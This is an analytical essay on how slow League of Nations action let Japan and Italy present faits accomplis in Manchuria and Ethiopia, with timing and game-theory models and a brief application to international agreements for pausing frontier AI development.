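# Slow sanctions and fast conquest in Manchuria and Ethiopia, and what they imply for stopping a prohibited AI project

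## The League's powers, the two crises and the question of timing

Between 1931 and 1936, two members of the League of Nations, an association of states whose main task was to prevent war, conquered territory belonging to other members. Japan occupied Manchuria, the north-eastern part of China, and Italy conquered Ethiopia, then one of the few independent states in Africa. China and Ethiopia appealed to the League, which found against the attacker in both cases, but Japan and Italy kept what they had taken. This was partly because the League's strongest members did not want to fight, and partly because Japan and Italy completed their conquests before the League's measures could stop them.

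### What the Covenant provided

The League of Nations' founding treaty, the Covenant, came into force in January 1920. Membership grew from forty-two states in 1920 to fifty-eight by the end of 1935, but the United States never joined. Members acted through two bodies in Geneva, the Assembly and the Council, and a permanent Secretariat served both. Every member had one vote in the Assembly, which normally met each September. The Council was smaller and met more often. Great powers held permanent seats on it, and the Assembly elected the other members. Either body could take up any matter that affected the peace of the world. Japan in 1931 and Italy in 1935 each held a permanent seat on the Council, the body that was supposed to restrain them.

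Substantive decisions needed the agreement of every member present, but procedural ones, such as appointing a committee to investigate, needed only a majority. In its handbook *Essential Facts about the League of Nations* (1936), the League admitted that unanimity could make a decision "more difficult or even impossible", though it maintained that the rule had not been an obstacle in practice. Members who abstained counted as absent, which made unanimity easier to reach. Some articles also excluded the votes of the parties to a dispute, so a victim's choice of article mattered a good deal.

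Four articles bear on the two crises:

- Under Article 10, members undertook to respect each other's territory and independence and to preserve them against external aggression. The Council would advise on how to meet that obligation.
- Article 11 made any war or threat of war a concern of the whole League, and any member could have the Council summoned at once. The article did not exclude the parties' votes, and lawyers disagreed about whether those votes counted. If they did, the accused state could block a decision.
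- Article 15 covered serious disputes that the parties had not sent to arbitration or a court. The Council, or the Assembly in its place, first tried to conciliate and then published a report with recommendations; the parties' votes did not count towards unanimity.
- Article 16 applied to a member that went to war in disregard of its covenants. The other members undertook to cut off all trade, finance and personal contact "immediately", and the Council had a duty to recommend what armed forces they should contribute.

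Article 12 gave the Council six months to report on a dispute, and members agreed not to go to war until three months after the report. The drafters hoped this wait of up to nine months would make war less likely, but a state that attacked anyway could use the time to advance while others investigated. Article 16 was meant to remove that advantage by applying as soon as a state went to war in breach of Article 12. However, someone still had to establish that there was a war and that it was a breach, and Japan never declared war in Manchuria.

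Members had also loosened Article 16 long before they used it. In October 1921 the Assembly adopted guiding resolutions, which are reproduced in a newspaper text on Papers Past, *Economic Sanctions*. Each member was to decide for itself whether a breach had occurred. The Council would recommend a starting date and a joint plan, and members could tighten the pressure by stages, cutting off civilian food supplies only if other measures were clearly inadequate. The Assembly thought a rigidly automatic system might cause trouble for the members applying it. The resolutions turned one immediate obligation into a series of separate decisions by dozens of governments.

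### Two crises

On 18 September 1931 Japanese officers staged an explosion on the Japanese-owned South Manchurian Railway, and the Japanese army used it as a pretext to invade Manchuria. China appealed to the League Council under Article 11 three days later, but did not invoke Articles 10 and 15 until January 1932. The Council sent a commission of inquiry led by the Earl of Lytton, a British peer. By the time it reached Manchuria in April 1932, Japan had already set up a puppet state called Manchukuo, according to the Library of Congress summary of the commission's report, *Situation in Manchuria* (League of Nations, 1932). The Assembly found against Japan in February 1933 and set up a committee to keep members from recognising Manchukuo, but League members imposed no sanctions. Japan cast the only vote against the finding and announced its withdrawal from the League a month later, according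 to the U.S. State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*.

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935, after ten months of tension that Ethiopia had repeatedly reported to Geneva. Four days later every Council member except Italy agreed that Italy had gone to war in breach of Article 12. An arms embargo followed at once and wider economic sanctions about six weeks later. This was the first time members had applied Article 16, and the League of Nations handbook describes its application as "neither immediate nor automatic". Italian forces took the capital, Addis Ababa, in May 1936, and members lifted the sanctions in July. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, had already admitted, in a statement reproduced in a chronology at ibiblio, that the sanctions had not achieved their purpose.

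The League lost time at different stages of the two crises. Against Japan it imposed no sanctions, and the whole delay came from investigating and debating. The Assembly gave its verdict seventeen months after the explosion, but Japan had set up a new state in less than seven. Against Italy, members reached a verdict in days and then had to wait for economic pressure to wear down a country that still had reserves. According to *Sanctions and Security* (Baer, 1973), League members thought limited sanctions had a fair prospect of success "over a period of time", but political surprises and the collapse of Ethiopian resistance upset the timetable.

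Slowness was only part of the problem in Manchuria, though. League members held back from sanctions even after they had a verdict, so a faster inquiry might have changed nothing. Prevention requires governments to be willing to act as well as able to act in time.

Some governments concluded that collective action was too slow even before the Ethiopian war ended. In April 1936, less than four weeks before Addis Ababa fell, Turkey told the other parties to the Straits convention that the machinery for collective guarantees was "too slow in coming into operation". Turkey had an interest in saying so, because it wanted new security terms for the Straits between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea.

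### The timing test

By the spring of 1932, Japan's position in Manchuria was a *fait accompli*, a gain that a state takes by acting first, so that its opponents must either accept it or bear the burden of undoing it. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of that political scientist's book *Taking Territory*, uses the term more narrowly, for seizing a small region and then trying to avoid war. This strategy has become more common since 1945. Before then, conquerors more often started a war and went on to occupy large territories. Ethiopia fits the older pattern, but outsiders still had to choose between accepting the conquest and taking on the burden of reversing it.

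That choice arises at the decisive result, the point after which outside pressure can no longer prevent the gain, only try to reverse it. In Ethiopia, that point came no later than the fall of the capital. It is harder to date in Manchuria, where the army took control piece by piece.

Sanctions are economic, financial or military measures against a state that has broken an agreement; without further description, the word usually means the economic and financial kinds. How fast they work depends on stocks and flows. A stock is what the target already holds, such as oil in tanks or gold in the central bank. A flow is what it still receives from outside. An embargo cuts the flow and leaves the stock untouched. Suppose a country holds *S* tonnes of oil, uses *c* tonnes a month and can still import *f* tonnes a month. Its oil will last

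*S* ÷ (*c* − *f*) months.

A stock equal to six months' use lasts six months under a complete embargo. It lasts twelve if the country can still buy half of what it uses, and it never runs out if sellers outside the agreement supply everything the country needs. Rationing makes the stock last longer by lowering consumption, *c*. League experts weighed the same quantities in February 1936 when they estimated how long an oil embargo on Italy would take to work, and their answer depended on American help.

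The response time is the whole period from the start of a violation until enforcement takes effect. It has four parts, and enforcement can prevent the gain only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to apply + time to take effect < time to a decisive result.

Both sides of the inequality measure time from the start of the violation. The League noticed Italy's violation almost immediately, took four days to decide, and took about six weeks to apply the main economic measures. The war lasted seven months, so the sanctions had roughly five and a half months to work, and they did not work in that time.

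A response that fails the test may still punish the violator, help to reverse the gain later or discourage the next attempt. But the League of Nations handbook describes the essential purpose of Article 16 as stopping the fighting and bringing the offender back to its obligations. By that standard, sanctions that hurt the offender only after the war is over have failed.

Because no term can be negative, one slow step is enough to fail the test, and speeding up the other steps will not change that.

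Detecting the violation was the easy step in both crises, because armies crossing a frontier are hard to hide. Ethiopia reported the Italian advance by telegram. Detection becomes slow when the violator can work in secret, or when outsiders can see that something has happened but cannot tell who did it.

A decision can stall because the facts are disputed or because the vote requires the accused state's consent. The Lytton Commission spent months on its inquiry into Manchuria, while the six-state committee that examined Italy's invasion of Ethiopia had forty-eight hours. The facts were clearer in 1935, and League experts had already done some of the thinking. That July, after a Council resolution condemning German rearmament, they had studied which economic measures might stop a treaty-breaking state without disrupting its whole economy.

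A decision then has to become law in each participating country. The 1921 resolutions asked governments to prepare legislation in advance so that they could act at short notice, which would let some of this work overlap with the earlier steps. Sanctions can also be only partly applied, or later dropped. Albania, Austria and Hungary stressed their special position towards Italy from the start, and Ecuador dropped its sanctions in April 1936, before the war ended.

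Enforcers have the least control over the last step, when sanctions take effect. They can close their own ports to the target in a day, but the target built up its stocks before they acted, and its remaining suppliers may have no obligation to cooperate. Enforcers also cannot fix the time the attacker needs, which is the right-hand side of the inequality. As Baer's account of the upset timetable implies, the states that imposed sanctions on Italy were also betting on how long Ethiopia would hold out. Military or financial help to a victim can therefore serve the same purpose as faster sanctions, because it lengthens the time the attacker needs.

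The same test now applies to proposals to limit frontier AI, meaning AI at or beyond the most capable level reached so far. In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. The world lacks such tools today, they wrote in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026). The fuller text, reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, adds that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. An agreement could ease that pressure if each side trusted the others to keep it, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how China and the United States might check each other's commitments. Such checks shorten the time it takes to notice a violation, but the steps that follow still take time.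 *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two countries, one ahead of the other, and finds that the pause can hold only if the follower would take at least as long to catch up as it takes to detect a secret advance and then begin a response.

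## How a fait accompli works and why it is hard to reverse

When a response comes too late to prevent a gain, outsiders have to reverse it. Reversal is usually harder, even if the attacker is no stronger than before, because the outsiders now have to make the next move.

### From seizure to acceptance

A state that wants part of its neighbour's territory can demand it and threaten war. *South China Sea*, a National Interest article on deterring land grabs, points out that such a demand warns the neighbour, which may then reinforce its border. If the state sends in troops without making a demand, the neighbour has little time to prepare. A state that makes a threat must also convince the neighbour that it is willing to fight, because it relies on the neighbour to concede the territory. According to slides on the fait accompli from NSI (2018), a state that seizes territory itself does not need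 this credibility at first, though credibility helps it keep control afterwards.

Once the troops are in place, the defender must accept the new situation or try to undo it. If undoing it requires force, the defender would have to start the war. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article about states that expand through repeated small seizures, quotes the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who wrote that the former defender "is now the potential challenger".

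The article models the choice as a game with two moves. One state decides whether to seize something, and its rival then either accepts the loss or retaliates, by war or by other means such as economic sanctions. The rival should accept if retaliating would cost more than the present and future influence it could expect to save. In simplified form, retaliation is worthwhile only if

*r* × (*v* + *w*) > *k*,

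where *v* is the value of what the rival has lost, *w* is the value of the further losses it would avoid, *r* is the chance that retaliation reverses the seizure, and *k* is the cost of retaliating.

Suppose *v* + *w* is 100 and *k* is 30. While the attacker's troops are still arriving, *r* might be 0.6, so retaliation is worth 60, which is more than *k*. A few months later, after the attacker has built fortifications and installed an administration, *r* might be 0.2. Retaliation is then worth only 20, and accepting the loss is the rational choice, even though the defender values the territory as much as before. The attacker therefore has a strong incentive to make the change as hard to undo as possible before the defender decides whether to retaliate. *Salami Tactics* notes that once the change can't realistically be reversed, retaliation can serve only as punishment.

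Speed helps the defender for the same reason. *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* (Colas 2022), an interview with a US Army officer, cites research by Dan Altman showing that a vigorous military response during a seizure is often enough to defeat it.

### Deterring an act and compelling its reversal

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two kinds of threat in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Deterrence aims to stop an opponent from starting something, while compellence, Schelling's own term, aims to make an opponent do something. A state deters by preparing its response and waiting, and the opponent decides whether to trigger it. Compellence usually requires the state to act first and keep up the pressure until the opponent gives way.

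Schelling illustrated the difference with two cars. A driver can block another car by placing his own in its way, and then has nothing more to do. To make him move by threatening a collision, the other driver would have to drive too fast to stop, while still leaving him time to get clear. Schelling argued that when both sides want to avoid a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that arranges the situation in its own favour and leaves the other with the "last clear chance", the legal term for the final opportunity to avoid an accident. An army that already occupies a territory is in the position of the driver blocking the way.

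Schelling saw that telling an occupier to leave has much of the character of compellence, even though it may look like enforcing an old prohibition. The demand needs a deadline, or the occupier can put off complying forever. It also needs to be specific, because "go back" leaves open how far. The enforcer must be able to keep up the pressure, despite the harm to itself, until the occupier complies, and must be able to stop it then. A successful deterrent threat spares the enforcer that harm because nobody has to carry it out.

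Sanctions meet some of these requirements. Enforcers can lift them, and cutting off supplies is less likely than an attack to provoke a violent reply. But Schelling observed that a blockade does little on the first day and not much more on the second. The occupier needs enough time to comply, yet with "too much time", he wrote, "compliance becomes unnecessary".

Economic pressure has sometimes forced an army to withdraw, however. In June 1945 French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, which France intended to annex. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left, and the French withdrew. They depended completely on those supplies, which a single government controlled. In 1935 the League had to coordinate dozens of governments against Italy, which had reserves of its own.

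### How often states take territory this way

Altman's *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017) compared how states have gained territory from their adversaries. Altman counts a seizure as a fait accompli only if it is limited and meant to avoid war. His leading example is Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. Russia occupied and annexed the peninsula instead of threatening to attack unless Ukraine gave it up.

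Altman counted 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli from 1918 to 2016. In the same period, only thirteen publicly declared threats led a state to cede territory. These counts include only gains, so they do not show how often either method worked when states tried it. They also leave out threats made only in private.

Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. In such places, a state can advance without clearly crossing a line the other side has promised to defend. Attackers have also increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison, according to Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020).

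Altman's 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, extends the data to 2024 and covers 175 attempts at conquest. The earlier total was for land grabs by fait accompli, so the difference of 63 is not the number of new seizures since 2016. The book also shifts the focus from how states gain territory to why they try and when the attempt leads to war. The Dickey Center notice lists image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers as frequent motives. Altman and Lee had already argued in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (2022) that the material or ethnic value of the land explains few of the seizures since 1945, and that these seizures often stem from career incentives within armed forces.

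If that is right, threatening a country's economy may have little effect on the people who start a seizure, since an officer can win promotion long before sanctions cause shortages. Altman and Lee studied the period after 1945, but the earlier Manchurian crisis also began with an explosion staged by officers.

Altman also shows in the book that expanding by fait accompli is risky, because miscalculated attempts started many of the wars since 1945.

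### Why a state might seize instead of bargaining

In 2016 the political scientist Ahmer Tarar published a model that explains why two states may fail to negotiate a division of territory, even though seizing it takes resources and may lead to war. As Hastey (2020) describes the model in *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, one state is satisfied with the status quo and holds something divisible, such as territory. The other is dissatisfied and can either open negotiations or try to seize a share.

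The obstacle is a commitment problem, in which one side does not believe the other's promise because the other would gain by breaking it later. In Tarar's version, which an article in War on the Rocks explains, the challenger does not believe that the defender will refrain from military preparations while they talk. The main condition for a seizure is that, after allowing for the costs and the risk of war, the challenger expects more from acting now than from the best deal it could get once the defender had prepared.

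An example with invented numbers shows how this can defeat a bargain that both sides would prefer. Suppose a surprise seizure is worth 35 to the challenger, and the defender would rather concede land worth 36 than suffer the attack. But the defender can fortify the border while they negotiate. A seizure would then be worth only 10, and the defender would have no reason to offer much more than that. The defender could promise not to fortify, but it would save most of the land by breaking the promise. The challenger foresees this, so it attacks before talks begin.

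Hastey's account puts more weight on missing information, which can also lead a dissatisfied state to seize territory instead of bargaining over it. Tarar also held the balance of power constant, but in Hastey's model it changes, and any shift in power can prompt a dissatisfied rising state to seize something if the losses from doing so are low enough.

Outside sanctions affect the challenger's choice only by adding to the harm it expects to suffer from a seizure. A challenger that expects sanctions to arrive late, or not at all, will give that harm less weight. If it also expects the defender to grow stronger, months of discussion about sanctions beforehand could even encourage it to attack early.

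### Whether the term fits Manchuria and Ethiopia

Some specialists think strategists use "fait accompli" far too loosely. Michael Kofman (2020), in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy*, reserves the term for limited land grabs by a state that expects its opponent not to fight. He objects to applying it to a Russian invasion of the Baltic states or a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, because those would be attempts to conquer whole countries, which would certainly resist. In his view, this usage confuses a bet on the opponent's political will with a plan to win a war quickly, and it leads planners to buy weapons for the wrong problem.

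Altman's categories support this distinction. The NSI slides call attempts to conquer entire states "brute force" and attempts to conquer small parts of them faits accomplis. According to Colas, Altman has found only four cases of brute force since 1945, compared with 65 limited seizures.

By this standard, Italy's invasion of Ethiopia was brute force, because Italy set out to take the whole country and expected to fight for it.

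Manchuria is harder to classify. Japan attacked only one region of China, did not declare war, and used a pretext that outsiders could argue about. Hastey describes Japan's early expansion as incremental and sensitive to risk, with Japan consolidating its gains in Manchuria before pressing further. This resembles a fait accompli, but Manchuria was an enormous, populated region, unlike the islands and mountain borders that Kofman regards as typical. Japan's seizure of it was a partial conquest that used many of the methods of a fait accompli on a much larger scale.

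A reasonable reply to Kofman, though, is that an attack can have more than one opponent. Ethiopia fought, but the League members that might have helped it did not, and towards them Italy's victory had the diplomatic effect of a fait accompli. The term has also been used for more than land grabs. The War on the Rocks article cites Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956 as a standard example, and Kofman accepts that states use faits accomplis to gain strategic position, as in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

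The wider use is defensible if it is clear who must choose between accepting the gain and undoing it. But Altman's statistics still don't apply, because they count small seizures and are of very little help in estimating an attacker's chances of conquering a whole country while outsiders hesitate.

### What makes a result decisive

Several things can mark the point at which a territorial conquest can no longer be prevented, and they do not always happen together. The most visible is control of the ground, but this is weak evidence on its own because an army may hold a town it cannot keep supplied, and the defenders may retake it.

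The collapse of the defender matters more to outsiders who are relying on sanctions. While the defender is still fighting, sanctions only have to weaken the attacker enough for the defender to survive. After a collapse, no organised force is left to exploit the attacker's shortages, so outsiders have to use sanctions to persuade the attacker to leave. Their task has changed from prevention to compellence, with all the difficulties that Schelling described. This is why the fall of Addis Ababa is the latest possible date for a decisive result in Ethiopia.

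Setting up a new government makes a conquest even harder to reverse. Once Japan had created Manchukuo, demanding that it withdraw meant asking it to abandon a state it had just founded. Manchukuo's officials also had their own reasons to oppose a return to Chinese rule. The founding of Manchukuo is therefore the latest sensible deadline for outside pressure to have succeeded in Manchuria, although it may have been too late even before then.

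Recognition by other governments usually comes last, and a gain can be decisive without it. League members refused to recognise Manchukuo, which denied Japan a legal title and preserved China's claim, but Japan's army stayed. Recognition matters more for whether a gain lasts, since governments that have accepted a conquest can hardly keep demanding its reversal.

Even a decisive result can be reversed. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, but both lost the territory when their opponents went to war.

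## How Japan occupied Manchuria before the League finished its inquiry

Japan's army took the main cities of Manchuria in less than five months, before the League's commission of inquiry had reached Asia. The army did not have to cross a frontier first because Japan already kept soldiers in a leased territory on the Manchurian coast and guards along the South Manchurian Railway. Japan also administered parts of the cities of Mukden (now Shenyang) and Changchun, according to *Japanese Aggression Against China*, a chapter from the judgment of the International Military Tribunal for the Far East (IMTFE), which tried Japan's leaders in Tokyo after 1945.

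Chinese troops put up little resistance at first. Zhang Xueliang, the marshal who governed Manchuria, was a guest at the British legation in Beijing on the night of the explosion. When he learned of the attack, he told his soldiers to return their weapons to storage and not retaliate, as Nish recounts in *Lytton Commission in Manchuria, 1931–1932*. China appealed to the League instead.

| Day | Date | Army in Manchuria | League |
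|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 Sept 1931 | Takes Mukden and Changchun | Council hears the first news |
| 3 | 21 Sept | Takes Jilin | China appeals under Article 11 |
| 12 | 30 Sept | | Council notes Japan's promise to withdraw |
| 20 | 8 Oct | Bombs Jinzhou | |
| 36 | 24 Oct | | Japan blocks a deadline for withdrawal |
| 62 | 19 Nov | Takes Qiqihar | |
| 83 | 10 Dec | | Council decides to send a commission |
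| 107 | 3 Jan 1932 | Takes Jinzhou | |
| 118 | 14 Jan | | Council approves the commission's members |
| 138 | 3 Feb | | European members set sail |
| 139–140 | 4–5 Feb | Takes Harbin | |
| 164 | 29 Feb | | Commission reaches Tokyo |
| 165 | 1 Mar | Founding of Manchukuo | |
| 215 | 20 Apr | | Commission begins work in Manchuria |
| 352 | 4 Sept | | Commission completes its report |
| 363 | 15 Sept | Japan recognises Manchukuo | |
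| 380 | 2 Oct | | League publishes the report |
| 525 | 24 Feb 1933 | | Assembly adopts its verdict |
| 533 | 4 Mar | Takes the capital of Jehol | |

The Japanese army held Mukden, Jilin and Qiqihar, the capitals of Manchuria's three provinces, three weeks before the League Council voted to send a commission of inquiry. Jinzhou was the last seat of Chinese authority in the south, and Harbin was the railway centre of the north. The commission's European members left port a day or two before Harbin fell.

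Japan controlled the cities but not all of the countryside. Fighting around Harbin in the spring of 1932 kept most of the commission from visiting Qiqihar, and the Japanese army did not reach the far north-western railway towns until that December. But the Chinese forces still fighting had no prospect of retaking the cities. In 1933 Japan went on to conquer the neighbouring province of Jehol.

### Where the 525 days went

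| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Explosion to the decision to hold an inquiry | 83 |
| Choosing and organising the commission | 55 |
| Voyage from Europe to Tokyo | 26 |
| Meetings in Japan and China before Manchuria | 51 |
| Work in Manchuria, further meetings and writing | 137 |
| Publication, debate and attempted conciliation | 173 |

The first 83 days mattered most, because the Japanese army took most of the important cities in that time. Resolutions under Article 11 needed a unanimous vote, and the Council counted Japan's. On 24 October thirteen members supported a resolution and Japan alone opposed it, so it failed. The text, printed in the League of Nations' *Official Journal* (1931), called on Japan to begin withdrawing at once and to finish before the Council met again on 16 November. The army entered Qiqihar on 19 November.

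The Council could pass only resolutions that Japan would accept, and Japan accepted promises that set no deadlines. In the resolution of 30 September, the Council noted that Japan would withdraw its troops to the railway zone as the safety of Japanese lives and property was assured. Japan could decide when that condition was met. Fighting also made the region less safe, so each advance gave the army a new reason to stay. China's delegate complained in December that the invasion had caused much of the lawlessness that Japan cited.

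An inquiry could have started much earlier. Before the September resolution, China's delegate had told the Council that a neutral commission was the best way to secure a prompt withdrawal. But Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, opposed the idea on 23 September. The Japanese ambassador had convinced him that outside pressure would weaken the civilians in the Tokyo cabinet. A few days later a Chinese vice-minister told the US consul general in Nanjing that the Council had become less enthusiastic once members knew the American attitude. *90 years ago today* reprints a telegram containing his account, which came second-hand from Chinese officials in Geneva, who may have wanted to pressure Washington.

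Japan itself proposed a commission on 21 November, two days after taking Qiqihar. The introduction to the Lytton Report, reprinted in the Chinese document collection *李顿调查团档案文献集*, gives the terms on which the Council agreed in December. They dropped the October deadline and again called on Japan to withdraw "as speedily as possible". The commission could investigate almost anything but had no power to interfere with either side's military arrangements. Japan also reserved the right to act against "bandits and lawless elements". China accepted with its own reservations and warned Japan not to promote independence movements in Manchuria. Manchukuo was founded less than twelve weeks after the Council agreed to the commission.

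This arrangement suited Japan because other governments could now say they were waiting for the facts, while the Japanese army remained free to change the situation in Manchuria. That doesn't prove Japan proposed the inquiry to gain time. Its government later said it wanted to correct the League's poor understanding of East Asia, and it may have expected a broad study of disorder in China to support its case. The historian Miklós Lojkó is less charitable, and blames the Japanese delegate's procrastination for delaying the Council's agreement to an inquiry until December.

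Choosing the commission's members took another five weeks, partly because both China and Japan had to approve them. The Press Association's *Manchurian Crisis* reported five names on 22 December, including Walker Hines, an American lawyer. When the Council approved the final list on 14 January, an American general, Frank McCoy, had replaced him. The other members were British, French, Italian and German.

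The voyage to Tokyo took up only 5 per cent of the total. The commission spent almost twice as long in meetings between its arrival in Tokyo and its arrival in Manchuria. It talked to ministers, bankers and generals in Japan, then stopped in Shanghai for twelve days and in Nanjing for six. It also travelled up the Yangtze to Hankou to hear a wider range of Chinese opinion. According to a later chapter of the Lytton Report, China had objected to any suggestion that the commission should delay its journey to Manchuria to study the recent fighting in Shanghai. The last delay before Manchuria was in Beijing, where the commission waited because Manchukuo, the state whose legitimacy it had come to examine, objected to Wellington Koo, the Chinese diplomat attached to the commission.

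The commission held these meetings because it saw its task as explaining the origins of the whole dispute and proposing a lasting settlement, which required hearing all sides. It could have established much sooner whether Japanese troops were still outside the railway zone. In fact, it sent Geneva a preliminary report on 29 April, nine days after starting work in Manchuria.

The League then waited for Japan's reply to the final report. It distributed the report to its members on 1 October but did not circulate the reply, *Observations of the Japanese Government on the Report of the Commission* (League of Nations, 1932), until 19 November. The Council began its discussion two days later, and the Assembly met in December. Japan could no longer block a decision, because China had invoked Article 15 on 29 January 1932. The verdict came 392 days after that invocation, partly because members disagreed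 about how long to keep attempting conciliation. According to *After the Enquiry*, a history of the report's reception, smaller states such as Sweden, Ireland and Czechoslovakia wanted a swift decision against Japan, while Britain and France tried to persuade Japan to make concessions.

### Promises that Tokyo could not keep

The Japanese army repeatedly acted against the assurances Japan gave the League. On 19 September 1931, Japan's delegate told the Council that his government had done everything possible to keep the incident local. That same day the army was taking towns along hundreds of kilometres of railway. On 28 September he said there would never be any question of a military occupation of Manchuria. Ten days later Japanese aircraft bombed Jinzhou, far outside the railway zone. In the December resolution both governments promised to avoid making matters worse, and thirteen days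 later the army began its attack on Jinzhou.

Some of these promises may have been sincere, but the people making them did not control the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force stationed in Manchuria. Lojkó describes how Ishiwara Kanji, a lieutenant colonel on its staff, had proposed fabricating a pretext for military action. On 19 September the cabinet in Tokyo decided that the fighting should not spread. Two days later the Kwantung Army took Jilin, and Japanese troops stationed in Korea crossed into Manchuria without the emperor's authorisation. The cabinet had not approved the operation, but it then agreed to pay for it.

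The officers had reason to expect that disobedience would go unpunished. In June 1928 members of the same army had blown up the train of Zhang Zuolin, Zhang Xueliang's father and predecessor, because they thought him an obstacle to a new state under Japanese domination. The prime minister, Tanaka Giichi, obtained the emperor's permission to court-martial those responsible. According to the IMTFE, the army's general staff objected that trials would expose military secrets. The army's hostility helped bring down Tanaka's government a year later. By May 1930 Itagaki Seishirō, another staff officer in Manchuria, was telling a friend that Zhang Xueliang should also be driven out to make way for a new state.

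The League had to consider both whether Japan's ministers meant their assurances and whether they could make the army comply. The Council had no way to check whether they could control the army, and it could not be sure that the same ministers would still be in office when the time came to withdraw. The cabinet that had made the promises resigned on 11 December 1931, the day after the Council relied on them again. Its successor lasted until naval officers assassinated the prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in May 1932. The commission had interviewed Inukai in March and had to return to Tokyo in July to learn the new government's policy.

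Tokyo did restrain the field army at least once. In late November 1931 the general staff ordered back a column advancing on Jinzhou, and the column obeyed. The army took the town five weeks later, after the change of government. Tokyo's assurances therefore had some value while particular people there were willing and able to enforce them, but they could not guarantee the withdrawal the Council needed.

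Stimson avoided putting pressure on Japan because he hoped that patience would protect its moderate ministers. They lost office anyway, which makes his reason look weaker, although nobody can know whether public pressure would have made them fall sooner.

### Whether a faster inquiry would have helped

One reason to think so is that Japan's position was much less secure in the autumn of 1931 than a year later. The government was divided, the army had not reached Jinzhou or Harbin, and Japan did not yet have Manchukuo to defend. Neutral observers in Manchuria could have contradicted the army's accounts within days and given the civilian ministers evidence to use against the army.

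An earlier start could have helped only to a limited extent. If the Council had accepted China's proposal on 30 September and every later stage had taken as long as it actually did, the commission would have reached each stage 71 days sooner. It would have entered Manchuria on day 144, just after the fall of Harbin, and completed its report on day 281, almost four months after the founding of Manchukuo. If it had skipped the meetings in Japan and China and gone straight to Manchuria, it could have arrived shortly before day 100, when the army was moving on Jinzhou, but still far too late for Mukden, Changchun and Jilin.

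A faster inquiry could thus have put witnesses in Manchuria before the conquest was complete, but it could hardly have produced a full report by then. Witnesses might have made the army more cautious. The actual commission did not have this effect in Manchuria, where fighting continued around it. In Shanghai, where a separate conflict had broken out in January 1932, the commission thought its arrival might have improved the atmosphere for armistice talks. But Chinese troops there had resisted for weeks and forced Japan to send three extra divisions, and several foreign powers had large interests in the city. Japan's commanders said their withdrawals had nothing to do with the League.

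The stronger objection is that governments already knew enough to act. On 22 September 1931, four days after the explosion, Nelson Johnson, the American minister in China, cabled Washington that this was "an aggressive act by Japan", apparently planned long in advance. RealClearHistory's *Japan's Conquest of Manchuria* (2016) also quotes his view that the operation was war by any definition. Johnson may have been too quick to rule out minor officers as the instigators, but the League did not need to settle that point to demand a withdrawal. The resolution Japan blocked in October would have set a deadline for withdrawal without any finding on who had damaged the railway.

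League members had also not agreed what to do once the inquiry established the facts. In January 1932 the US consul general in Nanjing reported that China intended to ask the League for economic sanctions, according to the U.S. State Department's *List of Papers*. But China's new appeal three weeks later did not cite Article 16, the sanctions article. League members tried no sanctions because the leading powers feared war with Japan during an economic depression and could not count on American help. The United States had done no more than send notes on 7 January, listed in the State Department's papers for that month, stating that it would not recognise gains made in breach of treaties.

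British diplomats in the region also had little interest in enforcement. Miles Lampson, the minister in China, advised the Chinese to "cut their losses over Manchuria". Francis Lindley, the ambassador in Tokyo, complained on the day of the Assembly's vote that the League had applied its principles as if they had come straight from heaven. Lojkó argues that such men still thought in terms of pre-war bargains between great powers, and that this outlook largely predetermined the League's failure. Two diplomats' dispatches cannot establish every government's motives, and an official in London warned that Lindley was too influenced by his surroundings. Even so, the dispatches make it hard to believe that the slow inquiry was all that kept Britain from acting.

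The preliminary report of April 1932 is the closest thing to a test of whether a faster inquiry would have changed the outcome. It reached Geneva five months before the full report was published, and League members still did not impose sanctions. But Manchukuo already existed by then, and the same information might have had more effect in October 1931. For a faster inquiry to change the outcome, members would also have had to agree beforehand on what they would do if it went against Japan.

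### What the delay bought

The long inquiry can be defended because it produced a finding that was hard to dismiss. The explosion was disputed at first. Japan said Chinese soldiers had caused it and then fired on a Japanese patrol. The commission reconstructed events at the site, interviewed foreigners who had been in Mukden, and rejected Japan's claim of legitimate self-defence. It also concluded that Manchukuo depended on Japanese troops and officials and had not come from a genuine local independence movement.

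The commission would have found it harder to reach that second conclusion in a hurry. Japanese and Manchukuo officials presented most of the local delegations that met the commission, and Lytton complained of being treated like a prisoner in Mukden. The commission therefore relied partly on private interviews and on about 1,950 letters in Chinese and Russian. Japan dismissed the Chinese letters as being of dubious origin, but collecting and translating them let the commission hear from local people in a way the official meetings did not.

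The report's balance also made it more persuasive. The commission acknowledged Japan's economic interests and the grievances on both sides, and it rejected a simple return to the situation before September 1931. It proposed an autonomous Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty, policed by a local force after other troops had left. All five members signed without reservations, and forty-two states voted for the Assembly's verdict, which drew heavily on the report. This agreement was an achievement, because many Western residents of China had at first sympathized more with Japan than with the Chinese Nationalists. The agreement gave governments a common factual basis for withholding recognition from Manchukuo.

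The inquiry did not stop the League from acting sooner, because not every decision had to wait for the complete report. The League could have separated the narrow question of whether Japan had withdrawn from the broad question of how to govern Manchuria. In December 1931 the Council's president, Aristide Briand, had asked the commission to report quickly if the troops were still there when it arrived. The Assembly also adopted a policy before the commission had entered Manchuria, declaring on 11 March 1932 that members should not recognise changes brought about in breach of the Covenant.

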